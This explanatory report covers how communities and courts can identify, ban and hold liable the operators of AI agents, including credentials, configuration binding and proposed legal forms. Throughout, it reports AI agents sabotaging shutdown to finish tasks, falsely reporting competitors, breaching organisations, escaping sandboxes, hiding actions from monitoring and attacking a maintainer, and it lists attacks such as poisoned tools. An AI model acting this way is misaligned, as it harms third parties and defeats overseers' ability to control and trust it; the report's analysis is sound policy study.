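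The agent insults other members, and the forum bans K7Q. Lena deletes the agent and starts another with a new name, a different model and a different internet address. When the new agent tries to register, the forum again asks for a pseudonym and a proof. The secret number and the forum's name have not changed, so the phone produces K7Q again and the forum rejects the registration. Lena cannot invent another pseudonym, because she could not produce a valid proof for it. The issuer will also not give her a second credential.

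| Question about the respawned agent | Can the forum tell? |
|---|---|
| Has an issuer certified a person behind it? | Yes |
| Has the forum already banned the holder of this credential? | Yes |
| What is the holder's name? | No |
| Is it a copy of the old agent, a corrected version or an unrelated one? | No |
| Is Lena using the credential, or has someone borrowed or stolen it? | No |
| Have other forums banned her? | No, because she has a different pseudonym on each |

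The ban also applies to Lena, since the forum cannot tell whether she or an agent is writing as K7Q. Even if she has corrected the agent's instructions, the agent stays banned unless the forum hears appeals.

The credential lets a forum exclude someone again, but not warn other forums about them. Lena might be M4T on a neighbouring forum, so a shared denouncement list that contains K7Q is useless there. A group of forums could have the phone use one name for all of them, like a broad arena in Friedman and Resnick's scheme. The other forums could then enforce a ban made by one, with the same loss of privacy.

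Small differences in design can make the ban ineffective. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes SyRA, an earlier scheme that gives each person one pseudonym per context, much as in Lena's case. The paper's own system instead gives each person a limited number of anonymous tokens per period, so a website can limit how often someone visits but cannot recognise a returning offender. The paper also considers a pseudonym that changes every period, with which a ban would last only until the next change.

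Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that people have a choice. If the forum accepts four, Lena can get four credentials and return three times after her first ban. If the forum tolerates three violations per pseudonym, she can commit 12 in total, while someone with free accounts could continue indefinitely. She might also report her phone lost. If the replacement credential contained a new secret number, she would escape all her bans at once. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that easy replacement could weaken the limit of one credential per person.

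### Binding the configuration

None of these credentials guarantees that an admitted agent will stay the same. Providers regularly update their models without notice, so even an honest operator may miss a change. Hu and colleagues favour configuration binding, which is meant to make such changes visible.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a version for organisations whose agents deal with each other. Each organisation certifies its own agents and records the approved model, tools and system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). It stores the prompt as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes. When an agent contacts another organisation, it sends a signed report of what it is running, and the recipient compares this with the record.

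They tested the checks in a simulation with five language models and 14 kinds of attack. The table gives the share of attempts that failed for four of them.

| Attack | Without the relevant check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| A compromised partner organisation sends requests | 37% | 93% |

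Across all 14 attacks, the full system raised the share from 43% to 84%. The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the software only had to compare two values and the simulation itself took the measurement. Outside the simulation, a dishonest operator could run one prompt and report another. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes hardware that addresses this by measuring the agent's software and model weights in a protected area and signing the result. If an agent uses a commercial model over the internet, the model's provider would have to supply part of this evidence, because the weights are on the provider's computers.

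Nguyen and Husain check an agent only when its request first enters the group of organisations, so agents that the request reaches later go unchecked. Their check also leaves out saved notes, so an agent could store "Fight back" in its memory file and still pass. But if MJ Rathbun's character file, SOUL.md, had counted as part of the system prompt, every edit by the agent would have changed the hash and locked the agent out until somebody approved the new text. The lockouts would have been inconvenient, but they might have led the operator to read the edits.

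Configuration binding can detect secret changes to a trusted agent, but it is a poor basis for a ban. If a forum bans a configuration, the operator can openly add one word to the prompt, get a new hash and apply again. In ATI, an agent's identifier comes from a cryptographic key, which its organisation can also replace. The organisation cannot easily avoid a ban on all its agents, like the one in the last row of the table. However, such a ban also affects those who did nothing wrong, as the Linux maintainers' ban on the University of Minnesota did.

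*Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties an agent to both its operator and its configuration. Its prototype checks the operator's biometrics and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show which program and configuration the agent is running. A community could then ban the operator and also detect changes to an agent it had admitted. Hu and colleagues consider proofs of this kind the most serious current attempt at configuration binding, though the proofs do not determine which changes should count.

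### Anonymity and the power of issuers

People with good reasons to post anonymously may fear any credential issued after a passport check. Adler and colleagues reply that a personhood credential reveals less than the photos of identity documents that some sites already demand. They admit that people may speak less freely if they do not trust the credential to protect their privacy. Sites can still track visitors by other means, and a dishonest site could ask for a passport photo by claiming that the credential needs to be renewed.

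Delegation through an OpenID provider reduces privacy because the provider takes part in each login and can follow an agent from site to site. South and colleagues suggest a separate pseudonym for each site, or signed credentials that users can present without going through a central provider. With separate pseudonyms, a site could still enforce its own bans as long as each user's pseudonym there never changed.

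Effective bans also make mistakes permanent, which is a harder problem. Today, a volunteer whom a moderator mistakes for an agent can return under another name, but K7Q cannot. Adler and colleagues want sites to explain their rules in advance so that people do not break them by accident. That would not help someone who broke no rules, so a forum that adopts these credentials also needs a working appeals process.

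Issuers would decide who can take part. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create extra ones for its own use. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open software and a choice of issuers. But each additional issuer gives a banned operator another identity, so a community that wants this protection has to accept weaker bans.

Some of the paper's authors work for companies with an interest in the subject. Its first author was at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that led development of World ID, a system for proving personhood. The paper discloses this connection and says it endorses no particular system.

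### People without documents, and credentials for rent

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Issuers could instead rely on biometrics or on people who know the applicant. Adler and colleagues also suggest that exclusion is less likely if credentials unlock extra features rather than basic access. A software project could apply this by letting credential holders skip probation while everyone else earns trust through their work. Banned operators could still return without a credential, but each new account would have to go through probation again.

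A banned agent can return more quickly by using someone else's credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that guarantees based on credentials hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share them. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations is already worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year. They propose that credentials expire or require regular checks that the original holder still has them. Sites should also limit how many accounts each credential can open, so that people cannot verify large numbers of accounts and hand them to bots.

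Chan and colleagues expect some people to hesitate before lending an agent's ID, since the borrower could permanently damage its record. That risk is less of a deterrent with personhood credentials, because the privacy that protects honest members also keeps other sites from learning of a ban. If Lena borrows her neighbour's credential and gets it banned from a programming forum the neighbour never visits, the neighbour loses nothing. Even so, an operator whose agent gets banned every week would need 52 lenders a year, whereas 52 ordinary accounts may be free.

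### Standards and deployments in late 2026

Most of the standards that agents could use were made for other purposes. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes SPIFFE, which gives programs their own identities. Before issuing one, its software checks details such as which user account the program runs under and which software image it runs from, so that a rogue program cannot obtain another's identity. This helps an organisation control its own agents, but a forum cannot use it to work out whom to ban.

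For agents that deal with strangers, Google's A2A protocol uses Agent Cards, which state what an agent can do and who operates it. The operator writes the card and no third party confirms it, so a moderator has about as much reason to trust it as the name that TomWikiAssist gave Wikipedia's editors. ERC-8004 also doesn't identify the person behind an agent. *Toward Web 4.0* concluded in May 2026 that no current standard guarantees that separately registered agents are independent of each other.

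Checks on agents' configurations are also at an early stage. On 15 October 2026, Nguyen and Husain examined the public code of several open-source tools for governing agents, including one from Microsoft. Where these tools checked an agent's model and tools, the result stayed inside the organisation running the agent, and the researchers found no way for outsiders to verify it. Nguyen and Husain have released their own software, which uses token formats from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

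The IETF also has a general architecture for such checks, called RATS. *Who Governs the Machine?* explains that RATS separates the machine that provides evidence from the party that verifies it and the party that relies on the result. This division would suit volunteer communities, which could leave the technical checking to a verifier they trust.

Credentials for people are further along. World ID issues one credential per person after a biometric check, and the associated Worldcoin project reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Some governments restricted its data collection but later lifted some of the restrictions. The Canadian province of British Columbia issues a similar Person Credential. Another deployed system, Privacy Pass, lets services limit how much each anonymous user can do.

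The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (December 2025) reported on a workshop of lawyers, technologists and former officials who warned of a "traceability crisis". They did not expect the industry to agree on good practice soon, so they called for minimum standards that work across platforms.

Wikipedia's bot policy, the Linux sign-off, Vouch and the rules of r/opensource all rely on ordinary accounts, names and lists. A GitHub project that wanted to ban people by credential would have difficulty because GitHub, not the project, registers accounts. The project could instead use its own software to check for a credential before accepting a pull request. This would keep out a respawned agent's code, but the agent's account would still exist.

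## Making operators legally liable for their agents

A forum can ban an operator it recognises, but only a court can make the operator pay for damage, and the court has to know whom to hold liable. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, opens with a story set in 2030 in which nobody knows who that is. A user lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, and they bring in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents tell the user that their home network has been using other networks nearby, including a defence contractor's. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

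### Finding the person and finding the agent

There are two problems in identifying who is behind an AI's action. *Thin identity* means linking the action to the person responsible for the AI, much as banks have to verify their customers' identities. *Thick identity* means identifying the AI itself as a lasting actor with stable goals, so that the law can penalise the AI that caused the harm.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, because the person behind the agent may be dead, abroad or broke. Even a wealthy operator nearby cannot check every decision, since people use agents to avoid that work. Arbel and colleagues compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law may hold Wal-Mart liable if it hired or supervised him carelessly, but they think it would be perverse if the law could not also punish the employee, who could have chosen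 not to kill anyone.

The comparison assumes that an agent responds to penalties. Arbel and colleagues think it does, because an agent that changes its plan when a tool is slow can also change its plan when an action carries a penalty. Their online simulation lets readers watch language models react to different legal penalties. But the agent has to know about the penalty when it decides. The coding agents Yang and colleagues studied rarely opened the rules of the projects they worked on, so there is little reason to expect agents to look up the law unprompted.

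The penalty also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both. Copies of an agent could resemble the twins in either case, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

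### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues would give AIs a legal form, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*, that rewards them for working out which of them belong together, rather than leaving this to courts. People own an A-corp and AIs run it. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its owners must disclose their names, and a sale of ownership takes effect only when it is publicly recorded. Many American states have looser rules for ordinary limited liability companies and let their owners stay unnamed.

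Each A-corp has a secret digital key, which its managing AI uses to sign the company's actions. The manager can also issue limited passes to other AIs, which might allow them to spend up to $100, for example, or only to view the network settings. Banks and websites check the signature against a public register. Anything an AI does with the key or a valid pass legally counts as the A-corp's own act, even if a helper AI exceeded its instructions. In the story, investigators could have traced the signatures from the unauthorised connection back to an A-corp and its owner.

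An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. If a court takes an A-corp's money, the managing AI's goal becomes harder to reach, so the manager has a reason to avoid causing harm. It also has a reason to be careful about which AIs it admits. Suppose the manager's task is to book a flight to Istanbul, and it wants help from a copy whose task is to book one to Copenhagen. With full access, the copy could spend the money on the wrong flight, so the manager might at first only let it research cars to the airport. Managers that trust the wrong AIs lose the company's money, and their A-corps fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, even though nobody has examined the AIs inside them.

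Hu and Rong dispute this prediction in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*. They argue that a fine reduces an A-corp's balance but leaves the models that made the decision unchanged. Bankruptcy removes badly run A-corps without teaching the AIs inside them anything. An AI may also prioritize its own task over the A-corp's survival. Hu and Rong cite tests of thirteen models in which several sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, one of them in up to 97% of runs.

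A manager that sees a fine in the accounts can plan around it without any change to its weights, just as an agent can follow a rule in a file that it loads every session. This weakens the objection about unchanged models. The objection about the AI's own task is more serious, because an AI with a single short task has no use for leftover money, unlike one that runs a vending machine for years and needs the company's money next month. An A-corp's incentives therefore suit long-running businesses better than agents started for an afternoon.

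Arbel and colleagues want the law to eventually require registration for agents that take economically significant actions, and to make businesses and platforms check it. A platform would normally see the A-corp's number and wouldn't need its owner's name, but investigators could obtain the name. A forum could then ban the number. The owner could return with a second A-corp unless the forum could learn from the register that both had the same owner, though registration costs and the capital each company needs would make this more expensive than opening a new account.

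### Registration that a court can take away

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mainly concerns agents with no traceable owner. Its model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it caused, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The court can do this without anyone believing that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI could be sued without having the right to vote.

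Under their proposal, certain AIs would need a registration certificate to do business, and could need a deposit or insurance to cover damage. They find a precedent in Roman law, where a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund to trade with and was liable only up to its value. If an AI caused serious harm, the authorities could revoke its certificate. The AI would then become a "digital outlaw", like a person denied the law's protection by a medieval court. Other agents would have to refuse to deal with it or risk penalties, and it would lose access to the most desirable models. The law could even let others seize its assets.

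That last power could easily backfire. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, agents falsely reported competitors to get them removed. The agents would have had a stronger motive if they could also have taken the competitors' money.

A permanent record would show which agent created which, so that a sanctioned agent could not escape through a copy. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to use it. An *individualist* system penalises the agent that caused the harm and lets similar agents carry on. A *relational* system also places its supervisors, its organisation and later agents of the same lineage under closer scrutiny. A new agent then needs a supervisor and an organisation willing to share the risk, which makes it harder for a sanctioned agent to return as a new one. However, the relational system also burdens agents that did nothing wrong. The record also depends on operators registering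 copies as copies. If an operator copies a configuration to another computer and registers it as new, somebody still has to notice the resemblance.

### An operator nobody can name

Neither proposal would clearly have caught the matplotlib agent's anonymous operator. The agent, MJ Rathbun, fixed bugs for free, which is hardly an economically significant action, so a requirement to form an A-corp might not have applied. If GitHub had been obliged to check every agent's registration, the operator would have had to register the agent or pass it off as a human user. Passing it off as human is the obvious way to evade both schemes, since they check only agents that present themselves as agents.

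If an agent isn't registered, a victim in the United States can still sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order websites to hand over account records. A model provider's payment records might have led to MJ Rathbun's operator. But Shambaugh would have had to start an expensive lawsuit to learn whom he was suing, with no guarantee of winning. Making platforms check registrations in advance moves this cost from the victim to the platform and the operator.

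Leibo and colleagues would sanction the agent itself if no operator could be found. But a court could have taken little from the agent MJ Rathbun besides its accounts and server, and the operator could have replaced both.

### An operator without money

A hypothetical example shows why it matters how much money is available to pay an agent's penalties. Suppose an A-corp can gain $100 by breaking a rule, with a 10% chance that a court orders it to pay $2,000.

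| Money in the A-corp | Most it can lose | Average loss from breaking the rule | Does breaking the rule pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2,000 | $200 | No |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 | Breaks even |
| $300 | $300 | $30 | Yes |

The poorest A-corp has the least incentive to behave well, and its victim receives at most $300 of the $2,000. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owner's liability to what they put into the company, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could go beyond this limit if the owner had put in too little money, mixed the company's funds with their own or used the company for fraud, but this would help the victim only if the owner had other money.

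The deposit suggested by Leibo and colleagues would be available before anything went wrong. In the example, it would have to exceed $1,000 to deter the A-corp and reach $2,000 to compensate the victim in full. Insurance would be easier for operators to afford, but it deters only if careless operators pay higher premiums, and Hu and colleagues point out that insurers lack the data to set such premiums. Like an entry fee, either requirement would also keep out some honest students and hobbyists.

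### An operator blamed for what they could not control

Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Hu and Rong's main example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber had disabled emergency braking during tests to prevent erratic behaviour. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal liability.

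Hu and Rong see the same pattern in a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot made up a bereavement fare policy. The comparison is unconvincing because Air Canada had more control than Vasquez. It chose to use the chatbot and could have tested it, restricted what it said about fares or taken it offline, whereas Vasquez had not designed the car or disabled its brakes. An operator who cannot predict what an agent will say may still have plenty of control over whether it speaks to customers.

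Hu and Rong would allow agents in high-stakes settings only if a person can intervene as fast as the agent acts, has a permanent right to stop it, and is liable in proportion to their actual control. Proportional liability would be dangerous without the other two conditions, because an operator who told an agent "respond how you want" could claim to have had almost no control and ask for a smaller penalty. MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped the agent on any of the six days after the attack, so a fair rule has to count control that operators have but choose not to use.

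Limited liability is a compromise. The owner of an A-corp would lose their investment even if they could not have prevented the harm, but their other property would be at risk only if they had told the agent to cause it, been negligent or abused the company. Volunteer communities can be less cautious about fault because their penalties are milder. An operator banned because their agent malfunctioned does not get a criminal record, and the community can lift the ban once the operator has fixed the agent.

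### An agent nobody runs any longer

Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it causes harm. Even if a rule had required the agent to have a human sponsor when it started, the victim would now have no one to sue. An A-corp would at least leave a fund for the victim, and the owner's heirs would presumably inherit the company along with its debts. If there were no heirs, a court could treat the agent like an abandoned ship, seizing its money and revoking its registration. The agent would then stop because it could not pay for its server.

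Operator liability depends on companies that obey court orders. Hu and Rong describe agents that hold their own cryptographic keys and run on decentralised networks designed to resist interference. A court may find that no single company can switch off such an agent. Other businesses could still refuse to deal with it, but that would have little effect if the agent doesn't need much from them.

It would be simpler to let every registration expire unless a living person renewed it, say once a year. An abandoned agent would then lose its access before it had done anything wrong. The delegation tokens that South and colleagues designed already carry an expiry date. But some abandoned agents may be useful. Leibo and colleagues mention one that people have come to trust to settle disputes, and expiry would cut it off too unless somebody took it over.

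### When the operator is a known company

In the best-known incidents of 2026, the operators were publicly identified companies with plenty of money and the power to retrain their agents. These are the cases where pressure on operators should be most likely to change how agents behave.

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes several other incidents that summer in which agents searching American government websites went beyond their instructions. Anthropic's Claude models breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models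 breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face and again in September. Condon reports the September pause alongside the incidents on government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes it to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access that month.

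Governments also applied some pressure. At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the Medicare breach and for the company's slow response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such breaches. Australia set up a task force to investigate, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

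Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. President Trump, meanwhile, said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

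### Did the pressure change the agents?

It changed how OpenAI reports incidents. The Australian government had waited 12 weeks after the Medicare breach for the first email. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time monitoring. He also promised to notify those affected before the company fully understood what had happened. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

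There is much less evidence about the agents themselves. The Medicare breach happened before the public learnt of the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot show whether the later criticism had any effect. The September incident is better evidence because it came after OpenAI's first pause, but it is only one incident, and the model involved may have had little in common with the earlier ones.

When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it had mainly changed the agents' surroundings. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments, stronger isolation and tests in which its own agents tried to break out. Of the four effects of a sanction, taking agents offline achieves exclusion rather than correction, because an agent without internet access cannot break into a government website, whatever it has learnt from earlier incidents.

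The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the test agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. The agents had been told to look for ways out, so the tests measured whether they could escape, not whether they would try to unprompted.

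On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI and Anthropic could do more than most operators because they train the models. They could use records of these incidents to train later models to stay within their instructions, and a penalty on the company would then affect the weights of later models. To show that the training had worked, they would have to give old and new models the same tasks, with the same opportunities to overstep, and compare how often each did.

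### What the law requires by December 2026

Ordinary liability law already applies to operators. Someone who uses an agent to defraud a customer is as responsible as if they had written the messages themselves, and careless supervision can amount to negligence. The newer laws in the table add to this, but most concern companies that build AI systems.

| Law | Applies from | Main requirement | Does it identify an agent's operator? |
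|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot disclosure law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | No, it is enough to disclose the bot |
| California's AB 316 | January 2026 | Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously | No |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must publish how they manage severe risks | No, it covers developers |
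| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers of defective products, including software, are liable for certain harm without proof of fault | No, but it helps victims find a manufacturer or someone who answers for it |

AB 316, which matters most to people who run agents, bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted on its own. Leibo and colleagues feared that this defense would shield owners. Operators can still argue that they took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm, and the law helps only victims who already know whom to sue.

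The Product Liability Directive deals more directly with missing defendants. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can turn to its importer or authorised representative, and a distributor who fails to name any of them can become liable instead. But the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not a damaged reputation, so it would not have helped Shambaugh. It also exempts free open-source software that isn't supplied as part of a business, which could include some of the programs people use to run agents.

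The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to put their name and address on those systems. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that fixes bugs or writes encyclopedia articles would not normally count as high-risk anyway. Under all five laws, the operator of such an agent can do as MJ Rathbun's operator did and leave a profile page that describes the agent without naming a person.
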